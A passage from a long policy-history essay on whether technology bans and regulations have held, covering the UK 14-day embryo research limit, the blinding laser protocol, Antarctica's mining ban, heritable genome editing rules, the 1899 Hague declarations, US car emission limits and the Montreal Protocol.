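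When Parliament revised the Act in 2008, it barred clinics from placing genetically altered eggs or embryos in a woman, but let ministers make one exception, with the consent of both Houses, to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Nobody was ready to offer the treatment then. Over the following years, the HFEA organised scientific reviews and a public consultation. In February 2015 MPs approved the exception by 382 votes to 128 in a free vote, and the Lords agreed by 280 to 48. The HFEA still had to license each clinic and approve each patient. It granted the first licence in 2017 to a clinic in Newcastle, whose doctors reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

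Ministers could not have used the power to allow anything else, and editing the genes of an embryo for use in a pregnancy remained illegal. Opponents could still say the exception shows that a ban has little force once someone offers a medical benefit, but Parliament had decided in advance which exception it might make, and it made that exception in a recorded vote when the evidence came in.

### The laboratories catch up

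In 2016, Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou's at Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, about twice as long as anyone had managed before, and ended their experiments within the 14-day limit. No American federal law required Brivanlou's team to stop, but it followed international guidelines that had adopted the British limit.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop on the limit soon afterwards. Its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, concluded that Parliament was unlikely to consider changing it without a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

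Pressure to relax the limit then grew. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines laboratories in many countries follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden research and called for public discussion of the limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Human embryo research*. In Britain the HFEA, which enforces the limit, supported extending it.

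The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published a much larger review in December 2026. It proposed a maximum of 30 days, which would let researchers study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the first stages of organ formation. Scientists who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a time limit for their project, and the regulator would make that limit a condition of the licence. The law would still set a maximum number of days, but each project's limit between day 14 and day 30 would depend on the regulator's judgement.

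The council drew on a public dialogue that included a meeting of 110 citizens. Norah Fogarty, a developmental biologist at King's College London, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the public wants research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists can do it only by studying the weeks when these problems arise.

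Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, was much less impressed. She objected that the citizens heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain the most from a change and had once promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases. She pointed out that scientists began asking for an extension once growing embryos for longer seemed feasible. She suggested that the limit may always have been "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept" rather than a moral constraint.

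### Would an extension mean the rule had failed?

Some MPs expected scientists to ask for more than 14 days, and in the 1990 debate Burt asked what Parliament would say when they did. Supporters of research could reply that the request took more than 25 years to come, and that the scientists are asking Parliament to change the law instead of breaking it.

If Parliament extends the limit to 30 days, the 14-day rule will not have held in the sense used here, because lawmakers will have abandoned it after scientists gained the means and a motive to exceed it. The rule has been tested only since 2016, and how severely depends on whether scientists could have grown embryos for longer. PoliticsHome reports that growing embryos beyond 14 days has become possible, while the Nuffield Council says only that it looks increasingly feasible.

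The regulatory system around the 14-day limit has a better record than the limit itself. Researchers stopped when they reached the limit, the regulator kept its authority, and the debate over what to do next is public. Someone who thinks the rule was meant to keep embryo research under democratic control could reasonably call an extension a success, but someone who thinks embryos deserve protection from the fifteenth day could not, because for that person the limit itself was the rule's purpose.

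It is harder to say what would justify a 30-day limit. The argument from twinning doesn't support it, because an embryo loses the ability to split long before day 30. An argument from sentience might support a limit somewhere in the following weeks, but it would need evidence about when an embryo could first feel anything. The expected medical benefits are a reason to extend the limit, but they don't explain why research should stop at day 30, since scientists would also learn something on day 31. If the limit moves again when laboratories can grow embryos for a month, Smajdor's description will look right.

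The 14-day limit may also become less important without anyone changing it. Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, which the Act's drafters did not foresee. Making one does not involve fertilising an egg, so there is no first day to count from and the limit does not apply. British researchers adopted a voluntary code for these models in 2024, as their predecessors had for embryos in 1985, but it sets no fixed limit on how long a model may grow.

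## Banning a technology before it has owners

When Parliament set the 14-day limit on embryo research, it did not stop any work British scientists were doing. Most bans are easiest to impose before a technology has owners, when the people who lose out are mostly those who might have benefited from it one day and who rarely know it.

A ban that disadvantages few people may also win little support, since few people campaign against things they have never seen. It may disadvantage more people if someone later finds a use for the technology. Bans on blinding lasers, Antarctic mining and editing the genes of future generations are still in force, but two bans from 1899, on gas shells and on bombing from the air, failed to keep either weapon out of the First World War.

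### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that most governments knew nothing about such weapons and thought they were science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the laws of war, and took part in the later negotiations.

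The ICRC held four meetings of experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied how lasers damage the eye and how soldiers cope with sudden blindness, partly because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. They warned that the weapons would be small, easy to carry and likely to spread. Few governments wanted blinding lasers, but most of those that didn't want them cared too little to negotiate about them. When states agreed to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon, they meant to discuss landmines. Only persistent pressure from Sweden kept open the possibility of adding a protocol on another weapon.

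By 1995 armies were close to fielding blinding laser weapons. That spring Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army had a rifle-mounted device, the Laser Countermeasure System, that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) estimates American spending on such weapons at more than $400 million, though the military had not fully fielded any of them.

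The American government opposed a ban. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for fifty prototypes of its laser rifle, and it hoped to buy about 2,500 in all. The next day the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that the department prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations to ban them. States adopted the protocol in Vienna six weeks later.

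Human Rights Watch had published details of ten American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress had written to Perry in July. Campaigners found the Chinese and American devices discouraging, but Doswald-Beck thinks they also helped, because ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future stopped being indifferent. If so, the best time for a ban may be the short period when a weapon is clearly coming but no army yet depends on it.

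The Pentagon also had little to lose from a ban. People who worked on the American programmes told Human Rights Watch that the weapons had very limited military use. In a large battle they would add little to guided missiles and shells, and in small operations they were heavy, expensive and unreliable. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for the ban, and the Army evidently saw some use in the laser rifle, which it planned to buy by the thousand. But the Pentagon cancelled the rifle in October 1995, which it would hardly have done if it considered the weapon vital.

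### What the protocol covers

Article 1 forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Without the second half of that phrase, states could have used a blinding laser that also had another combat function. During the talks, the French delegation understood "specifically" to mean exclusively, while the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and persuaded the delegates to write its meaning into the text. The article also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone.

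The protocol does not forbid making or keeping the weapons. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate. It also does not cover temporary blindness, or blinding as a side effect of lasers that armies use for other purposes, such as measuring distances, guiding bombs or disabling optical equipment. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses, but it is unclear whether it protects a soldier looking through binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental, because a laser does nothing to the binoculars and blinds the person holding them.

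These gaps explain much of the protocol's success. Armies already depended on lasers for aiming, and Britain had warned that a stricter draft would force it to restrict their normal use. The drafters limited the ban's burden by leaving out nearly everything that armies already owned.

Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out the strange result that an army may not use a laser designed to blind a soldier permanently but may use one that burns the soldier to death, subject to the usual laws of war. It also attacks the ICRC's premise that blind people can hardly work or live independently. This is a serious objection to basing a rule about one technology on the feelings and medical assumptions of the moment, although rejecting the premise doesn't make deliberate blinding acceptable.

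### Compliance since 1995

By March 2025, 111 states had joined the protocol, according to the United Nations disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, reported that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict.

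Compliance is less clear for weapons close to those the protocol bans. Human Rights Watch (1998) found that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but seemed to be turning others into "dazzlers", which are meant to blind people only temporarily. In December 2015 the Chinese military's newspaper reported that China had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". This probably did not violate the protocol, which lets states own such weapons, although the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, called it an apparent violation.

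Chinese forces have also pointed lasers at foreign crews. Cronin's *Countering China's Laser Offensive* describes incidents near China's base in Djibouti in 2018 that left two American airmen with minor eye injuries, and a Chinese destroyer's use of a laser against an American patrol aircraft in February 2020. Rahmat's *Philippine Parola-class vessel hit by Chinese laser, says coastguard* reports that a Chinese coastguard ship aimed a laser at a Philippine vessel on a resupply mission in February 2023. The negotiators had armed conflict in mind, but these incidents happened in peacetime, and nobody has shown that any of them caused permanent blindness.

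States therefore appear to have followed the protocol's wording, but they have had little reason to break it, and the ban has hardly been tested. A dazzler can often stop a driver or spoil a sniper's aim, so an army gains little by blinding them permanently.

### A model for banning autonomous weapons?

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, often point to the laser protocol. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged members of the same treaty to ban these weapons in advance, as they had banned blinding lasers twenty years earlier. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, replied later that month that the laser ban was a poor guide for autonomous weapons.

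Crootof combined two historical studies of weapons bans, one of them her own, into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. A ban does better if the weapon is ineffective, if something else can do the same job, if armies have not yet adopted it, if its effects are well understood, and if outsiders can identify a violation. Blinding lasers met most of the conditions. Autonomous weapons, in Crootof's view, met only one, which was that they could provoke public campaigns. They were already in use, and they could react faster than any person and operate where a person would die. There was no agreement on which existing systems counted as autonomous weapons, a problem Crootof also stressed in a longer article of the same year, *The Killer Robots Are Here*. An inspector might not be able to tell from the weapon whether a human had chosen its target.

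In its memorandum, Human Rights Watch had already conceded the main difference, which is that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and autonomous weapons might. It argued that this makes an early ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't answer Crootof's question of whether states would accept one and keep it, since armies will not give up a weapon that could transform warfare.

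The memorandum's argument about the spread of weapons is stronger. At the ICRC's 1991 meeting, experts told the richer states that their monopoly on blinding lasers would last 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own soldiers would be the victims. An army can accept this argument out of self-interest. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons say much the same, and in a July 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers predicted that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". States are harder to persuade this way when their temporary lead is very valuable, and the lead in blinding lasers was worth very little.

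Events so far support Crootof. In November 2026 the treaty's members held their seventh review conference in Geneva and failed to authorise negotiations on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them, but the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia held that existing law was enough. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

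The objectors had far more to lose in 2026 than in 1995, when the United States dropped its opposition three weeks before the conference opened. Campaigners blame the rule that every member must consent, but the members also worked by consensus in 1995.

### Mining in Antarctica

Nobody has ever mined Antarctica commercially. In the 1980s the states that govern the continent under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 wanted rules in place before anyone tried. After six years of talks, in June 1988, they adopted a convention on mineral resources that would have permitted mining under strict conditions. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the negotiators assumed that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment.

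That assumption soon looked doubtful. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. In April the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, said on television that he had reservations about the convention. On 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign it and would seek a ban on mining instead.

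The convention needed the approval of all seven states with territorial claims in Antarctica, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates `Wilderness' Status for Antarctica* explained that week. Australia and France both had claims, so either could block it alone. Other governments were angry because Australia had joined the consensus a year before. Nineteen states eventually signed the convention, but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

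In October 1991 the same group of states signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. In a little over three years, they had gone from agreeing to regulate mining to banning it. This would have been very hard if companies had already been drilling, with workers on the ice and governments collecting royalties. Prospectors could only guess what lay under the ice, and even a rich deposit would have been extremely expensive to reach.

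### Entrenchment by treaty

*Entrenchment* means using legal devices to make a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. A constitution can entrench a rule by requiring a larger majority to change it. A treaty does so by requiring other countries to agree before one country can change the rule.

The Madrid protocol is a strong example. It took effect in January 1998, and for its first fifty years it can change only with the agreement of all the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, the states that vote on how to run the continent. *Introducing the Protocol*, from the environmental coalition ASOC, explains that the mining ban continues indefinitely and that 2048 only opens the possibility of a review, though many people believe the ban expires then.

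Article 25, which the Biodiversity Center of Japan reprints, sets the terms for changing the mining ban. From 2048 any consultative party may ask for a conference. To adopt a change, the conference needs a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change takes effect only when three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of those states. A binding system for deciding whether and how to permit mining must also be in force before the ban can end. Australia or France could therefore block mining after 2048, just as they blocked the convention in 1989.

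The United States refused to sign without a way out, and agreed to the final text only after a compromise in July 1991. Hawke welcomed the compromise in a statement on the Australian government's PM Transcripts site. If a review conference adopts a change and the change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. The earliest a state could leave by this route is about 2053.

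When states must agree unanimously to change a rule, the existing situation continues if they fail to agree. Unanimity therefore makes Antarctica's mining ban, in force since 1998, hard to repeal, but it also makes a ban on autonomous weapons hard to create, because none exists yet. This is another reason for lawmakers to act early if they are confident that the rule is right.

No one has made a serious attempt to mine, so we don't know how the ban would fare against one. If a powerful state began drilling, other members could protest or retaliate, but they have no police force to stop it.

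### Editing the genes of future generations

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an embryo, so any child born from it can pass the change on. European governments agreed to forbid it well before anyone could do it reliably. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened the Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine for signature in April 1997, fifteen years before the precise editing tool CRISPR. Article 13 allows doctors to alter a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of any descendants.

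About thirty states have ratified the convention. Britain found it too restrictive and Germany found parts of it too permissive, so neither signed. A member can leave on about three months' notice, whereas a party to the Madrid protocol would have to wait until 2048 and then for a conference. Changing the text is harder than leaving, because no member can rewrite Article 13 alone. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed the article in 2021 and left it unchanged.

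The United States has no comparable treaty or permanent law. In December 2015, some months after Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos, Congress added a clause to the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency may not spend money to acknowledge any application for research that deliberately creates or modifies an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change, and any such application is treated as not received. Because a clinical trial of this kind cannot lawfully start without the FDA's clearance, the clause effectively bans pregnancies from these embryos, though scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money.

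Congress has renewed the clause every year since, although it expires with each budget and so ought to be the weaker device. It has lasted because it is part of a spending bill that Congress has to pass for other reasons. Staff start from the previous year's text, so a member who wants the clause out has to pick a public fight over genetically modified babies, and until recently almost nobody stood to gain from that. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

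The yearly clause is easier to correct than a treaty because Congress could end it, narrow it or add exceptions in any budget without asking another country. In practice, Congress has changed it very little. The clause also blocks mitochondrial donation, and Congress has made no exception like Britain's. Lawmakers reconsider a rule at its yearly renewal only if someone presses them to. Unlike a treaty, the clause would lapse if its supporters failed to get it into one budget.

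The first known breach of the general prohibition happened in China, where neither device applied. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. China's health ministry had forbidden such procedures in 2003, but its rules carried little punishment. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and since 2021 implanting an edited embryo in a woman has been a specific crime in China.

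In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, some with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. But the technology has started to acquire owners. That same year an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and said that it would not attempt pregnancies unless research showed them to be safe. One young company and its investors are a small lobby by Washington's standards, but even a small lobby could threaten a clause that depends on nobody objecting.

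### The Hague declarations of 1899

Doswald-Beck calls the laser protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle, but this overlooks two declarations from the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. One forbade projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The other placed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods.

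Neither weapon had an established maker or user, which some delegates thought was a reason to wait. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to support the gas declaration, arguing that no practical gas shell existed and that nobody could yet say whether it would be crueller than a torpedo, which drowned sailors by the hundred. Another American, William Crozier, persuaded the conference to put a time limit on the balloon ban. Crews could not aim from the balloons of the day, he said, but later balloons might strike so precisely that they would shorten wars and spare lives.

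The balloon ban mostly failed before the First World War. It had lapsed by the time a second conference met in 1907, when airships and aeroplanes were flying. The delegates renewed it until a third conference, which never took place, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. An Italian pilot bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and during the war German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain. A temporary ban lets governments reconsider once they know more, but these governments reconsidered just as the weapon became useful.

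The gas declaration had no time limit and still bound the European powers when the war began. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the French lines. Germany could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile, and that a shell containing explosive as well as gas did not have gas as its sole object. The laser protocol's negotiators avoided the second problem by covering weapons designed to blind even if they also have other functions. The gas declaration's wording mattered less as the war went on, because Britain was using gas within months and both sides later fired enormous numbers of gas shells. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

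Governments gave up almost nothing when they banned gas in 1899. By 1915 Germany had the world's largest chemical industry, large supplies of chlorine, and an army stuck in trenches and looking for any way to break through. The declaration provided for no inspections, and the only penalty for breaking it was retaliation. It also stopped binding anyone once a state that had not joined it entered the war, so each government had reason to doubt that it would last.

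The 1925 ban on using gas does not fit well with the idea that early bans are the strongest. States agreed to it after the main armies had all owned and used gas. Italy broke the ban in Ethiopia, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. But although the ban was harder to accept than the 1899 declaration, it lasted better between Germany and the Western Allies, who did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War even though both sides had large stocks. Soldiers and civilians by then knew what gas did, commanders had found it disappointing, and each side expected an immediate reply in kind.

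### Technologies that states chose not to build

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, argues that people underestimate how often states and inventors hold back from developing a technology. Cancelled weapons are less likely to be remembered than those that were built. Historians may also decide later that a cancelled project could never have worked, even when the people who cancelled it thought it could. Maas's examples range from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet.

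A short version of the list has 17 entries, some covering several projects. Maas credits treaties with ending the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War and, together with worries about risk, with the decision not to pursue various exotic nuclear weapons and missile defences. A third entry, Japan's restrictions on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, came from government decree. Most of the others involve cost, danger, bureaucratic rivalry, fashion, or a failure to see the opportunity. By this count, law accounts for about one entry in six.

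Even this may overstate the role of law. The United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, after newspapers exposed the operation, and the treaty against using the weather as a weapon opened for signature five years later. Historians have found that Japanese villagers kept large numbers of guns for hunting and protecting their crops. However, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered ended without a bomb. Maas's short list gives no cause for them, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 surely had some part in several, so counting them as one entry understates the role of law.

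The tally also treats law and lack of interest as competing explanations, though the laser and Antarctic bans needed both. Governments accepted them because they expected little from the technology. If interest returns, a ban can still matter because someone has to argue for repeal in public, or break a promise to other states, instead of quietly approving a budget. The weather treaty may have this effect if anyone learns to steer storms.

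Belief in a ban can deter people even when no ban exists. Maas describes how English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for a very long time because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas does not conclude that restraint in developing advanced AI would be easy or necessarily wise. Restraint has been easiest where a project was long and uncertain and offered no profit along the way, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. But AI companies can sell each intermediate product while they work on the next, and many firms and states are developing AI at once.

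## Rules that an existing industry had to meet

Almost nobody stood to lose money when governments banned blinding lasers and Antarctic mining. American carmakers stood to lose a lot in 1970, when Congress ordered them to cut exhaust pollution. So did the chemical companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, when governments limited production in 1987. Both industries fought the rules for years and won concessions, but new American cars eventually met the limits, and the industrial countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses.

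Neither rule went against majority opinion. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had strong support from both parties, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, and the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987 by a unanimous vote, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. But the Act required more than existing technology could achieve, and states signed the protocol before researchers had settled what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica.

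### Limits that no car could meet

The Act required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models (EPA, *Decision of the Administrator*, 1973). This cut the limits from 34 to 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide and from 4.1 to 0.41 for hydrocarbons. A limit on nitrogen oxides was to follow a year later. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports that Congress deliberately went beyond what existing devices could do and based the limits on health, not cost. Manufacturers risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits.

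Buyers would probably not have brought about cleaner cars on their own, since a driver who pays extra for one gets almost none of the benefit. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, the president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that people would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars, so regulation had to shape the market.

Congress let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if the companies had tried in good faith and still could not comply. To decide, he had to judge what was technically possible, but since 1969 an antitrust settlement had forbidden the carmakers to share research on exhaust controls. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel calls the result an information vacuum. The EPA tried to fill it with hearings and technical assessments between 1972 and 1975.

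Carmakers asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, refused in May, and they sued. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Judge Harold Leventhal worried that if one of the three big carmakers could not comply, the government would probably relax the limit for all of them, leaving a rival that had already paid to meet the original limit at a disadvantage.

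Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay in April 1973, but he set interim limits at about half of what 1974 models were allowed to emit. Time judged that he had outraged both sides about equally. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the EPA of capitulating to the industry, and the carmakers were angry that the interim limits were so tough.

Most manufacturers met the interim limits by fitting 1975 models with an oxidising catalytic converter. Exhaust flows over a metal catalyst, where carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA also required these cars to run on unleaded petrol. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove, because they have to lose oxygen while the other gases gain it. The three-way converter removes all three pollutants at once if the engine keeps air and fuel in almost exact balance. Catalyst makers,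 not carmakers, led its development, and it spread through new cars between 1979 and 1981.

By then Congress had postponed the limits again. In a message held by the Gerald R. Ford Library, President Ford had asked Congress to keep the interim limits through the 1981 models because he feared that separate laws on exhaust and fuel economy might work against each other. Congress granted much of his request in 1977. Chen and colleagues give the date when each original limit finally took effect.

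| Exhaust gas | Original limit (grams per mile) | First due | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 models | 1980 models |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 models | 1981 models, with waivers for about a third of 1981 and 1982 cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 models | 1994 models, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

### Does a postponed rule count as having held?

Carmakers had the means and a motive to fight the emission rules from the first day, and they defeated the 1975 deadline for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The limits themselves survived a decade of lobbying, including a failed attempt to weaken them from the 1983 models onwards, so by the definition used here they held. The nitrogen oxide limit fared worse. Congress gave it up in 1977, and new cars did not have to meet it until 18 years after the original date.

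The delay did harm, since a car sold in 1976 would pollute for years. But even the interim limits of 1975 were 63% below the 1970 limit for hydrocarbons and 56% below it for carbon monoxide. Ruckelshaus could demand that much partly because the law required a 90% cut, which carmakers would have faced in full if they had rejected his terms. If Congress had asked in 1970 only for what the industry called feasible, it would probably have got smaller cuts by 1975.

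The best argument against postponement is that it rewards whoever tries least. Chrysler spent only 10 to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford, which raised suspicions that it was stalling, yet it got the same extra year. But Chrysler was also the smallest of the three and had less to invest, so the EPA could not easily tell whether it was unwilling or unable to comply.

The industry had mostly argued that the limits were too expensive rather than impossible to meet. Chen and colleagues found that carmakers tended to overestimate the cost and regulators to underestimate it, with the carmakers further off. Exhaust controls on a 1981 car cost roughly $875 to $1,350 in 2002 prices and reduced new-car sales only slightly. Cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

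### What governments knew about ozone in 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but concern then faded. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) note in *There's Money in the Air* that by the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2 and 4%.

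In 1985 British scientists reported a huge loss of ozone each spring over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. When states signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or natural processes had caused the loss. Soon after the signing, measurements from research aircraft tied it to chlorine. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had also fallen, by 1.7 to 3%. An assessment for the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 1989) found strong evidence that compounds of chlorine and bromine were primarily responsible for the Antarctic hole.

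Maxwell and Briscoe argue that public fear drove the negotiations while the science was still uncertain, because a "hole" in the sky alarmed people in a way that a gradual decline never could have.

### The first target and the trade rules

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), required industrial countries to freeze their production and use of CFCs at 1986 levels from the middle of 1989. They then had to cut to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer. The cut to 50% would happen automatically unless its opponents won over two-thirds of the members voting, and those members accounted for at least two-thirds of members' CFC use.

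A country that stayed out might have attracted the factories that members were closing. The protocol therefore required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect, and later to ban imports of products containing them. Members also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if none remained in the product. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its CFC use, so each tonne it sold to them counted against its own limit. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it obeyed the limits anyway.

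Downs and colleagues argued that a demanding treaty needs a credible threat against countries that cheat, and here trade measures provided one. Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) cites economists who credit those measures with solving the enforcement problem and bringing nearly every country into the treaty.

The trade bans did not stop all cheating. Scientists reported unexpected emissions of one of the main CFCs in 2018, years after its production should have ended everywhere, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–29 October 2021* (2021) describes growing concern about gaps in monitoring. The bans also work only against countries outside the treaty, and by then almost no country was outside it.

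### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

A change to a treaty normally binds a state only after the state ratifies it, which can take years. The Montreal Protocol has a faster route, called adjustment, for substances it already covers.

1. At least every four years, starting in 1990, members review the limits with the help of expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.
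2. A proposal for a new limit or date goes to all members at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough. In the 1987 text, the countries in that majority had to account for at least half of members' use of the substances. The current text, in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), instead requires a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
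4. The United Nations notifies the members, and six months later the new limit normally binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

A dissenting state can leave the treaty, but it would then face the trade bans. The change takes effect internationally without any parliament's approval, though governments may need new national laws to carry it out.

Members used the procedure almost as soon as it was available. According to UNEP's *Final Report*, Mustafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, presented the panels' findings to a working group in 1989 and proposed ending CFC production by 2000. Members agreed to this in London in June 1990. The next adjustment, made in Copenhagen and set out in UNEP's *Annex I* (1992), moved the deadline up to 1996 and exempted only uses that members agreed were essential.

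| Meeting | CFC limit in industrial countries, as a share of 1986 levels | Halons (fire-extinguisher gases) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from 1989, 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |

At the London meeting, members also wanted to control chemicals that were not on the treaty's list. This required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it and took longer than the adjustment procedure. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect in August 1992, and by July 1993 only 65 states had ratified it, according to the United Nations' *Montreal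 Protocol Handbook*.

### DuPont changes its mind

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs and had spent a decade arguing that governments should wait for better science. In September 1986 it said that a worldwide limit would be prudent and called for a protocol. It also said that it had published a list of possible substitutes in 1980, but that none were on sale because neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to make them. DuPont thought that with the right incentives, companies could produce them in volume in about five years.

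In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March in a letter quoted by *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, writing that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel reported its findings in mid-March, and by the end of the month DuPont had announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

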